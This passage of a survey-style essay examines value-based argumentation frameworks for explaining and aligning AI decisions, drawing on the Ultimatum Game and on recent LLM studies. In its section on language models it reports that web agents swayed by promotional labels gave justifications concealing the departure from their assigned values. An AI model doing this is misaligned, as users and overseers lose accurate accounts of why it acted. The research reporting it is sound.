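*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* compares newer systems on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, such as whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. Its own speaker-based method, Qnt-Arg, takes the starting score from a separate "decision model", which returns probabilities for given answers. The versions with two layers of arguments did as follows:

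| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.4% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.4% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral starting score | 74.8% |

Qnt-Arg helped most when the decision model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33 new ones.

The graph can still show which arguments determined a close decision. In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave the side in favour a score of 0.385. The arguments raised this to 0.526, which correctly predicted a win. Without the influence of two rebuttals, the score would have been 0.492 and the prediction wrong. A program could name those two rebuttals in a contrastive explanation, much as the government names its preference for life over freedom.

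The same paper's second method, Qlt-Arg, uses a graph to mark which pieces of evidence are acceptable and then has a language model make the decision. The model sees all the evidence and can ignore the marks, so the graph does not guarantee a faithful explanation. With ten pieces of evidence per question, the graph marked every piece as acceptable in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. In those cases, the marks did not distinguish one piece from another.

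In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) build one graph for each possible decision and reuse it for every case. They tested their system, ArgEval, on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model wrote the arguments from clinical guidelines, and each argument applied only to patients who met its conditions. The test paired 360 invented patients with nine treatments, and the correct answers came from rules an oncologist had reviewed.

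The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the answers, against 86.3% and 87.8% for the two language models on their own. The worst version matched only 44.3%. In a further experiment, Dejl and colleagues looked at a single patient for whom one version had ranked treatments wrongly. They adjusted the strengths of some arguments and clarified two descriptions used to extract facts about patients. This raised the version's match rate over the whole set from 80.1% to 87.8%. Correcting a shared graph can improve many later decisions, though a bad correction could make many of them worse.

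None of these systems has a value ordering for a user to change.

### What user studies measure

High accuracy does not show that people understand the explanations. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website that displays an ArgLLM's graph and lets users challenge it, which would make it easier to study whether people understand the explanations. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations, and the ArgEval paper leaves user studies to future work. Liao and colleagues expect their robot's arguments to increase trust but do not test this. They cite a 1995 study of expert systems by Ye and Johnson, who found that justifications changed users' attitudes more than other kinds of explanation did.

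Research on robots' explanations has had mixed results. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that a robot's explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions. It also cites Kerzel and colleagues (2022), who found that explanations at several levels improved comprehension.

Many studies ask people what they think of the robot or its explanations. *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (2024) reports an online study in which 60 people rated a robot's verbal, embodied and graphical explanations, and examines whether finding the explanations useful went with greater trust. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports an online study that measured how people perceived two competing simulated robots and how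 competent the robots seemed.

*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) comes closer to the frameworks discussed here. An AI assistant argued with participants over several rounds about whether a venue suited an event. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue. The study tested whether the program could estimate from the dialogue what participants knew, and whether their trust grew over the rounds.

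None of these studies directly tests explanations from a value-based framework. Researchers could give people the government's explanation, with or without the outweighed objection, and ask what the government would do if slower driving did not save lives. People who understood its priorities should answer that it would do nothing. Measuring trust instead would be a poor substitute, because a good explanation can justifiably lower trust. For example, someone who learns that the government ranks its budget above saving lives may well trust it less.

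## Checking the model against how people judge and act

An explanation that cites someone's value ordering is accurate only if the ordering predicts what that person would decide. To check this, we need evidence for three claims:

- People respond to attacks as the framework says.
- Each person's choices fit one ordering, which stays the same from case to case.
- An ordering learned from some cases predicts the person's choices in others.

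How much it matters that the model fails to match how people judge or act depends on what the model is for. Someone who recommends the framework as a good way to reason can regard people's departures from it as mistakes. But an agent that acts for a person, or tries to persuade one, needs to predict that person correctly.

### Whether people reinstate arguments

In Dung's framework, if argument B attacks argument A, and argument C then defeats B, A is as acceptable as if nobody had raised B. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested this in two experiments in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. In one of their examples, A is that Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill. B is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit it. C is that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. They found that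 C only partly restores people's acceptance of A.

Rahwan and colleagues also tested a harder structure, in which C and D attack each other and both attack B. For example, B is the argument that Cody flies because Cody is a bird, C is that Cody is a rabbit, and D is that Cody is a cat. The grounded extension is empty, but every preferred extension contains A, the argument that Cody cannot escape by flying. A recovered about as much as in the simpler structure, which Rahwan and colleagues take as evidence for preferred extensions over grounded ones. This favours Bench-Capon's choice of preferred extensions, although that choice affects a VAF only when an audience has several of them, as in the dispute over Carla's supply of insulin.

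The incomplete recovery is harder to interpret. It may mean that an objection leaves some doubt even after someone has answered it, which a framework that only accepts or rejects arguments cannot represent. But a singer can have a speech disorder, so participants may have found C unconvincing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people how convincing they find each argument on its own.

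Neither structure involves values, so these experiments don't test resisted attacks, which are what a VAF adds to Dung's framework. Hal's case could test them. Researchers would first ask people whether life or property matters more, then how confident they are that Hal was justified (A). They would ask about A again after telling people that it is wrong to infringe property rights (B), and once more after telling them about compensation (C). If the framework is right, B should not affect the confidence of people who rank life first. The confidence of people who rank property first should fall after B and recover after C. Asking the life-first group whether they accept B, before they hear C, would show whether they remove the attack or reverse it.

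### What people do in the Ultimatum Game

The most detailed comparison between value-based reasoning and human behaviour uses the Ultimatum Game. A proposer receives some money and offers part of it to a respondent. If the respondent accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the respondent will accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this will offer as little as possible.

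People rarely play this way. A 2004 meta-analysis of thirty-seven papers by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% on average and that respondents rejected 16% of offers. Most earlier experiments had used university students, so Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes worth a day or two's wages (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). Mean offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia.

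Rejections varied just as much. Tsimané respondents in Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% of the money or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. No society fitted the money-maximising model. Only Hadza proposers, in Tanzania, came close to the offer that would have earned them the most, and Hadza respondents often rejected offers.

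### A model with six values

Bench-Capon, Atkinson and McBurney (2012), in *Using argumentation to model agent decision making in economic experiments*, modelled the game with six values: the proposer's money (M1), the respondent's money (M2), generosity (G), equality (E), the proposer's contentment (C1) and the respondent's contentment (C2). Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, published in 2018, use the same values with four sizes of offer:

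| Offer | If accepted | If rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 50%) | promotes M1, M2, G, C2; demotes E | promotes G; demotes M1, C1 |
| Equal (50%) | promotes M1, M2, G, C2 | promotes G; demotes M1, C1 |
| Fair (35–50%) | promotes M1, M2; demotes E | demotes M1 |
| Low (under 35%) | promotes M1, M2, C1; demotes E, C2 | demotes M1, C1 |

(By its own definition, equality should also be promoted when the respondent accepts an equal offer.)

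These labels are too coarse to predict an offer from an ordering alone. Every accepted offer promotes M1, whether the proposer keeps 80% of the money or 40%. The proposer also has to guess the response, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon think their earlier work relied on assumptions about the other player that nobody could justify. They therefore replace the ordering with numerical weights and calculate an expected utility:

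EU(α) = p × u(j₀) + (1 – p) × u(j_w)

Here α is the agent's action, j₀ is the joint action it hopes for, p is the probability of j₀, and j_w is the worst joint action that could result instead. The utility u of a joint action is the weighted sum of the extents to which it promotes each value, with demotion counted as negative. The agent can then compare its actions for every p without modelling the other player's values.

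In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weights a player gives to her own money and the other player's help determine whether she should cooperate. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Atkinson and Bench-Capon count gains and losses from 1, the least a player can get by defecting. Suppose a player gives her own money a weight of 1 and the other player's money a weight of w. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 4 – w. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 4w – 1 and defecting is worth 0. Whatever the other is likely to do, she should defect if w is 0.2 and cooperate if w is 0.7. If w is 0.5, she should cooperate only if the other's probability of cooperating is below about 0.67.

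In all three cases she ranks her own money above the other player's, so the ordering doesn't determine her choice. Even if the weighted model predicted people's behaviour perfectly, this would not show that an ordering of values alone could predict it.

### Do the value profiles fit?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave weights to seven of the fifteen societies, with the Au and Gnau sharing a profile. The table compares the model's predictions with the offers that Henrich and colleagues recorded, and lists the two Hadza camps separately:

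| Group | Weights above zero | Predicted offer | Most common offer | Mean offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | M1 0.3, G 1 | equal | 50% | 58% |
| Orma (Kenya) | M1 0.3, C2 1 | equal | 50% | 44% |
| Machiguenga | M1 0.3 | low | 15% and 25% | 26% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | M1 1, M2 0.8, G 1, E 0.5 | equal | 50% and 40% | 51% |
| Hadza, big camp | M1 1, M2 0.8, E 0.5 | equal if p < 0.4, otherwise low | 50% | 40% |
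| Hadza, small camp | as above | as above | 20% | 27% |
| Gnau | M1 0.5, C1 1 | fair if p < 0.4, otherwise low | 40% | 38% |
| Au | as above | as above | 30% | 43% |

The first four predictions match the most common offers. The other four depend on p, the probability that the respondent accepts, and there are two obvious ways to estimate it.

Respondents in each of these four groups accepted at least 60% of all offers, so if we use all offers, the model predicts low offers in all four. This is wrong for the big Hadza camp and the Gnau. If we use only offers of 20% or less, the model is right for both Hadza camps. But Gnau respondents accepted three of six such offers, so the model still wrongly predicts a low offer for them. Au respondents rejected the only such offer they received, so the model wrongly predicts a fair offer for them.

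Each method gives six correct predictions out of eight. Atkinson and Bench-Capon claim a match in all eight, but they use the rejection rate for low offers with the Hadza and the overall rejection rate with the Au and Gnau. They also say the Gnau's high rejection rate should lead to a fair offer, although the Gnau's acceptance rate of 60% is above the model's threshold of 0.4. They describe the Au as shifting towards lower offers than the Gnau, which is true of the most common offer but not the mean.

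Six out of eight is better than the four we would get by always predicting an equal offer. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights after Henrich and colleagues had published the results, and they say the profiles reflect their own opinions of each society's values. They also relied on ethnographic descriptions from the same paper as the offers. Each profile has six weights, five of which are free because only their ratios matter. Six profiles therefore have 30 free numbers, although Atkinson and Bench-Capon set many of them to zero.

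The results also depend on how much each offer promotes or demotes each value, but the paper gives no numbers for this. With the Hadza weights, for example, rejection demotes only the proposer's money, whether the offer was low or equal. The best offer can therefore change at p = 0.4 only if the model counts rejection of a low offer as a bigger loss than rejection of an equal one, even though the proposer ends up with nothing either way. The model also compares offers as if respondents were equally likely to accept all of them. In the big Hadza camp, respondents rejected four of the five offers of 20% or less, but only one of the 21 larger offers.

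A simpler explanation fits the data quite well. Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much they gain from cooperating and how much they rely on markets, and these two rankings explained 68% of the variation in mean offers. This figure also comes from fitting the data, but with far fewer free choices.

### Testing the profiles on new cases

Eight of the fifteen societies have no profile, so researchers could test the model on them. The Tsimané, like the Machiguenga, produce almost everything within the family. If we give them the Machiguenga profile, the model predicts low offers. This profile fits them only in part. Nearly half of their offers were 30% or less, but their mean offer was 37%, and 50% was one of their most common offers.

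We can also test a profile by applying it to a different game. In the Dictator Game, the recipient cannot refuse, so we can set p to 1. The Orma profile then predicts an equal division and the Hadza profile a low offer. As predicted, the most common gifts were 50% among the Orma and 10% among the Hadza. This is better evidence than the original matches because nobody adjusted the weights to fit the Dictator Game results, although those results appeared in the same 2001 paper.

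Even so, it does not show that any individual has a stable ordering, since members of a group can have many different orderings even if the group has one most common offer. Henrich and colleagues also suggest that people look for a familiar situation that resembles an unfamiliar game. The Orma, for instance, called a game about contributing to a common fund *harambee*, their name for village collections for schools and roads, and gave 58% of their stakes. If people behave as they would in the familiar situation, their choices may change when they associate the same game with a different situation, even if their values stay the same.

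Atkinson and Bench-Capon recognise that a proper test would first establish each participant's values, perhaps with a questionnaire, and then compare the model's predictions with what that person does.

### Whether language models act on the values they are given

We can ask the same questions about language models, which are easier than people to test in many controlled trials. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four web agents on 14 tasks, such as booking a flight or renting a car, on copies of real websites. They ran the tasks without a persona and with 12 personas, each with either a general value, such as universalism, or a specific preference, such as choosing vegan options.

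The personas consistently moved the agents' choices in the expected direction and changed how the agents searched, for instance by making them use more of the relevant filters. Without a persona, the agents tended to favour frugality and conformity. But six of the tasks included promotional labels, such as discounts and "best seller" badges, and these often overrode the persona. The agents justified the resulting choices in ways that concealed the departure from their assigned values. An explanation in terms of values can therefore be wrong even when the agent has an explicit value to follow.

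A defender of value orderings could reply that an agent that chooses the discount ranks saving money above its assigned value. We can test this by adding or removing a red discount label while keeping the final price the same. The agent saves the same amount either way, so if the label changes its choice, a preference for saving money cannot explain the change.

This study tests whether agents follow one value, but not whether they rank several consistently. To test consistency, we could ask a model to rank some values, give it dilemmas in which each pair conflicts, and compare its choices with its ranking. Each pair should appear in several situations, because a model might put privacy above money when choosing a phone but not when choosing a flight.

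Answers chosen by tossing a coin would fit some ordering of the values 75% of the time with three values, 37.5% with four and about 12% with five. A test with only three values therefore provides very little evidence for the model.

### How to validate a new model

The following procedure would work for people or for language models:

1. **Fix the model first.** Write down the arguments, attacks, value labels and treatment of failed attacks before seeing anyone's verdicts. If the model uses weights, fix the extents of promotion as well.
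2. **Choose cases that could prove it wrong.** In the speed camera example, some ordering explains every possible choice of policy, so a single choice cannot count against the model. A pair of cases can. For example, no ordering fits both of the decisions about cameras that the three ministers reached by voting on pairs of values.
3. **Learn the ordering from some cases and predict the rest.** If several orderings fit the first set, the held-out cases should include some on which they disagree. A case that comes out the same under every ordering tests the graph but not the ordering.
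4. **Compare the predictions with rivals.** Try the other orderings, a model without values, and a simple rule such as "always offer half". Try another participant's ordering as well. If it predicts just as accurately, learning this person's ordering has added nothing.
5. **Count the verdicts that no ordering explains.** In Hal's case, there are 16 ways to accept or reject the four original arguments, and a VAF allows only two of them for people who rank life and property. Someone answering at random would give one of those two an eighth of the time, so the model needs to do much better than that.
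6. **Repeat some cases later.** If people often change their answers to an identical case, no fixed ordering can predict them reliably, and the model should not take all the blame for its errors.

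## Judging whether a value ordering can represent alignment

If an ordering passes tests like these, an agent can use it to predict what a person would decide and act accordingly. Whether this makes the agent aligned with the person depends on the definition of alignment, and the literature rarely supplies a good one. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found their definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow".

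### A definition of alignment

A value-based framework allows a precise definition of alignment. An agent is aligned with an audience if it does what the framework accepts under that audience's value ordering. In each situation, the agent must perform an action that has an argument in the audience's preferred extension, without treating overridden objections as instructions. If there is no such action, it must leave things as they are.

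The agent has to meet this standard across a range of situations. An agent that always installs speed cameras makes the same choice as the government that ranks the budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, when slower driving saves lives. When it doesn't, the government would do nothing, but the agent would still install the cameras.

The definition concerns what an agent does, so the agent doesn't have to contain an ordering. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner describe a program that allocates school places and was designed to promote equality. The program applies rules about factors such as grades and disability, but nothing in it represents equality. It could still be aligned with an audience that ranks equality first.

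All this defines alignment with an ordering. The disputed claim is that an agent aligned with someone's ordering is thereby aligned with that person.

### The case for using an ordering

A person can read an ordering of four values in a few seconds, object to it and change it. Most alignment research offers nothing comparable. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers and found that the majority never define values and rely on people's preferences as a substitute. (They found the papers by following citations of four influential works, most of them about learning from human feedback, so the sample probably over-represents this approach.)

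Preferences also mix values with beliefs, as in the petition against a lower speed limit. An agent that learns only from votes against speed cameras cannot distinguish voters who expect motorists to ignore the cameras from voters who care about privacy. An agent using the graph would know that a successful trial might persuade the first group but not the second.

A third advantage is that the framework can keep a separate ordering for each audience. Smart and colleagues report that current methods of fine-tuning language models treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone. With separate orderings, a program can also compute what all the audiences accept, although in some disputes, such as the one over speed cameras, they agree on no policy.

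### Ten lives or one

A value ordering cannot easily represent how much of a value is gained or lost. Many people would find it reasonable to accept cameras that save ten lives a year but not cameras that save one, because saving one life a year does not seem to justify filming everybody.

Leaving other values aside, the graph has two arguments. One is for installing the cameras because they promote life, and the other is an objection that they demote privacy. The objection attacks the argument for the cameras, and nothing attacks the objection, so the cameras are acceptable if and only if she ranks life above privacy. It doesn't matter whether they save ten lives or one, because an AATS+V labels the transition with a plus for life in both cases. Under either ranking, the framework therefore accepts both sets of cameras or rejects both.

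One fix is to set a threshold, so that a policy promotes life only if it saves at least five people a year. Ranking life above privacy then gives both of her verdicts. But the threshold applies to every decision, so the agent would have no argument for moving a road sign even if that would save one life a year without making anyone worse off.

A better repair is to split life into two values, a large gain and a small gain, and rank privacy between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon similarly distinguished two grades of lost progress for the farmer crossing the river. With this split, the argument for the cameras that save ten lives promotes the large gain, so the privacy objection does not defeat it. The argument for the cameras that save one life promotes the small gain and is defeated. Nothing attacks the argument for moving the road sign, so the agent moves it.

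| Method | Cameras, ten lives | Cameras, one life | Road sign, one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| life > privacy | install | install | move |
| privacy > life | reject | reject | move |
| life > privacy, with a threshold of five lives | install | reject | no reason to move it |
| large gain > privacy > small gain | install | reject | move |

The repair makes the ordering longer and raises the number of possible orderings from two to six. Three of the six make no sense because they rank a small gain in life above a large one. The other three differ only in whether privacy comes first, second or last. But splitting each of the four values in the speed camera example in two gives 40,320 orderings, of which 2,520 rank every large gain above the corresponding small one. An agent would need at least 12 yes-or-no questions to identify one of these, compared with five for the original four values.

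Two grades may not be enough either. Someone might give up privacy only to save at least five lives, but exceed the budget to save at least two. Life then needs three grades (five or more, two to four, and one), with privacy ranked between the first two and the budget between the last two. Each further value that competes with life can add another cut-off.

The grades also make the result depend on whether the agent judges choices separately or together. Suppose ten towns each consider cameras that would save one life a year. An agent that ranks privacy between the two grades rejects the cameras in every town. If the government proposes the same cameras as a single national programme that would save ten lives a year, the agent accepts it.

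Splitting a value can also disable attacks between arguments that used to share it. In Hal's case, F (Hal is endangering Carla's life) defeated A (he was justified) for every audience, because both promoted life. If Hal faces certain death and Carla only a slight risk, a modeller could label A as promoting a large gain in life and F a small one. F would then not defeat A under any sensible ordering. That seems right if the risk really is slight, but the person who grades the risk has then decided the outcome, and the audience cannot change it by reordering its values.

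### Weighted sums

A weighted sum, like the one Atkinson and Bench-Capon used for the Ultimatum Game, handles amounts without any grades. If each life saved counts for 1 and the loss of privacy in one town counts for –5, cameras that save ten lives in that town score 5 and cameras that save one life score –4. The ten towns no longer cause a problem, because their cameras score –4 in each town and –40 across all ten. Several small benefits can also together outweigh a large loss, which an ordering never allows.

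The drawback is that the total hides the conflict. A score of 5 could mean that a policy saves ten lives but reduces privacy, or that it saves five lives and leaves privacy intact. A program could show the conflict by listing the separate terms, but each term is still only a number. Suppose someone answers the privacy objection by showing that the cameras photograph only speeding cars. A graph can include this answer as a new argument that attacks the objection, whereas in a sum someone has to change the –5 for privacy, which leaves no record of the reason.

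A weighted sum also needs a common scale. Smart and colleagues trace this idea to value monism, the view that everything good is good because of a single value, such as pleasure. Strong monists think we can measure that value in equal units. People can use weights without being monists, but they still have to state how many lives a given loss of privacy is worth. Someone may be sure that saving ten lives would justify the loss and that saving one would not, but have no idea about four.

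Some evidence suggests that comparisons are more reliable than numerical scores. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several language models how strongly short texts supported or opposed particular values. When the models gave scores from –10 to 10, the sign flipped in 48% of cases. Calculating the scores from rankings of the texts reduced this to 29% and brought the results closer to human labels. But the calculation treats each value separately, so a score of 6 for security and a score of 6 for power need not represent equal amounts. Such scores could help a modeller decide what counts as a large or small gain, but they don't establish how much of one value is equivalent to a given amount of another, which a weighted sum requires.

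With enough grades of each value, an ordering becomes a kind of common scale, since it ranks every amount of every value in a single list, though nobody has to say how far apart the entries are. An ordering therefore suits decisions with a few coarse differences in amount, especially if the people affected will want to know what the agent gave up. For repeated decisions about quantities that people already know how to trade, such as time and money, a weighted sum is more suitable.

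### Priorities that change with the context

Another objection is that people don't have one ordering for all occasions. A traveller might put security above privacy at an airport but reverse that order at home. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes value systems as "elastic and context-dependent", not as a rigid hierarchy. Morgan and Wyner also doubt whether preferences should stay fixed.

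Choices sometimes change because the facts or the amounts have changed, even though the ordering has not. A bag search takes a minute and might prevent a disaster, while a camera in the bedroom records for years and might prevent a burglary. If values are graded, one ordering could explain both of the traveller's choices. In other cases, the value labels are too shallow. Morgan and Wyner give the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges, perhaps because of the taste, and suggest that taste is then the more important value to represent. "Privacy" may likewise cover several concerns that should have separate labels.

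If the person's priorities really change with context, we can give them a separate ordering for each context. An extended framework can represent this explicitly, with one argument that security matters more at airports and another that privacy matters more at home. But the contexts must be few, and somebody must define them before seeing the decisions. If every decision could have its own ordering, almost anything an agent did would count as aligned.

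### Values that someone cannot rank

People may also be unable to rank two values. Bench-Capon's framework permits values to be left unranked, and sometimes this does no harm. The farmer, for example, never ranks his chicken against his seeds, but he gets home with both because he never has to choose between them.

The framework handles unranked values badly when a choice is unavoidable. An attack succeeds if the two arguments' values are unranked, so someone who cannot rank life against privacy gets the same result as someone who ranks privacy first, and the agent does not install the cameras. An agent should therefore check whether its decision depends on an unranked pair of values, and say so if it does.

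The framework also treats values that someone cannot compare as if she had judged them equal. These attitudes differ when one option improves, for example by saving one more life. If she had judged the options exactly equal, she should now prefer the improved one, but if she could not compare them, she may still be undecided.

### Missing arguments and the choice of audience

An agent can satisfy the definition and still do the wrong thing because its graph leaves something out. For example, an agent using the first speed camera model would have installed cameras for every audience. Other methods have the same weakness, but argumentation at least gives a way to look for gaps, because an unanswered critical question marks a place where an argument may be missing. *TRACE* scores an argument partly by the proportion of applicable questions that have been answered. A high score shows that the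 argument has withstood the standard objections, but the questions may not cover every objection.

The framework also cannot determine whose ordering the agent should follow. An agent could be fully aligned with the selfish driver who mounts the pavement to save time. Smart and colleagues say that alignment research hardly addresses whose values count. They report, as one consequence, that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed its method made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the method. Under the definition given here, such a claim is incomplete until the company names an audience, and then others can test it.

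Naming the audience does not make the choice of audience legitimate. Bench-Capon's rule against selfish orderings excludes some audiences but leaves many, and combining those by majority vote can produce a cycle instead of an ordering. McKinlay and colleagues include this political problem in their definition of alignment as a continuing process of balancing the demands of different groups. A value ordering can record the outcome of that process at one time, but the people affected need a way to have it reconsidered.

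### How researchers align language models now

Current work on language models mostly tries to change what the models write. The dominant methods train a model to produce the kind of answer people prefer, using their judgements about which of two answers is better. Other methods steer a model towards a value profile. In VALUEFLOW, the profile specifies how strongly the model should express each value in its response. Using profiles also improved predictions of survey answers. Phi-4's accuracy on the religion attribute, for example, rose from 44.5% to 57.4%.

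These intensities measure how strongly a text expresses a value. Although they resemble the amounts that an ordering lacks, they don't measure how many lives a policy would save or how much a person is willing to give up to save them. A response can express strong concern for both life and privacy without settling whether to install the cameras.

Steering can also wear off. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between one language model playing a user and another playing an assistant, steering each towards one of two opposing values, such as self-direction and security. Without steering, all three assistant models favoured self-direction over security, and universalism over power. When the user and the assistant were steered in opposite directions, the value the assistant originally favoured usually prevailed. Steering that seemed to work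 early on often faded or reversed. The researchers measured the values with a classifier that uses the model's internal activity and has an F1 of only about 0.6, so the details are uncertain. The models were also fairly small and old by 2026 standards.

Asking a model to reason about its values first may not do much to make it follow them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit and Zhang, 2026) used 4,941 everyday scenarios to compare the values that models stated with the dialogue they then wrote. The two often diverged, even when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the final dialogue worked more reliably than correcting the reasoning. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested models on 115,000 pairs of prompts and found that they also do not reliably keep the same stance when a question is framed from opposite sides.

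### What argumentation could add

These findings suggest a role for a framework outside the language model. The model could draft the arguments and talk to the user, while a separate program computed which actions are acceptable under the user's value ordering and blocked any others. The model's stated values would then matter less, because the program would check its actions. The program would still depend on the model's labels, so someone would have to check those.

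*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes a way to obtain the arguments and preferences. It starts from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system remains uncertain about what people value and keeps learning by observing them, asking questions and taking instructions. Under the proposal, the system would learn through "inquiry", a dialogue in which the person and the system reason together and neither tries to win.

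In their simplest example, an assistant offers its user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user chooses Miami and, when the assistant asks why, replies that Dubai has unethical labour practices, according to Amnesty International. Her answer gives the assistant a reason it can apply to other destinations and a factual claim it can check. Her choice alone would have shown only that she preferred Miami, perhaps for its beaches.

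A second example shows how a dialogue can examine an ordering. A user says that abortion should be illegal because all humans have a right to life. The system replies that a ban would violate a woman's right to choose, and the user answers that the right to life takes precedence. In Bench-Capon's persuasion game, this declaration would end the matter. Here the system asks why, and the user's conclusion is unsupported until she argues for the preference itself. The system could also ask what she thinks of the death penalty. If she supports it, she has contradicted herself, and she might respond by restricting the right to life to people who have not killed anyone. If neither side can justify its ranking of the rights, the system offers evidence about the consequences of each policy.

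This approach answers some of the earlier objections. A person who cannot rank two values can say so, and one whose priorities depend on the context can explain how. *AI Alignment Dialogues* makes a related argument about agents that help people change their habits. Such an agent should support the behaviour its users want to adopt, but data about their current behaviour could teach it to support the habits they want to change.

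Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want a formal guarantee that a dialogue will establish a claim exactly when the participants' combined beliefs justify it. The guarantee would require both participants to be honest and to put forward every relevant argument, which they consider reasonable because the participants are cooperating. This is a large assumption about language models, since the web agents swayed by promotional labels gave justifications that concealed the influence.

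So far, the proposal is mostly a research plan. Modgil had already argued for this kind of joint reasoning in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, and parts of the formal theory exist. One system has the desired guarantee and can handle arguments with unstated premises. Another lets participants argue about preferences, but it models persuasion. Nobody had combined the two when the 2024 paper appeared. The paper's preliminary tests suggested that language models could identify the scheme behind an argument and explain their answer, although they confused similar schemes, as people do. They were worse at identifying which critical question an argument answered.

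Models have improved a lot since then, but little or no published work seems to test the whole process with real users. Researchers would have to elicit a person's ordering through dialogue, let an agent act on it, show the person the arguments on both sides, and then ask whether they endorse the agent's actions. Realistic tests are scarce even for systems without language models. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 papers on reasoning with values and found that the most common limitation was the complexity of running such systems in the real world, followed by doubts about whether they would work beyond their original examples.
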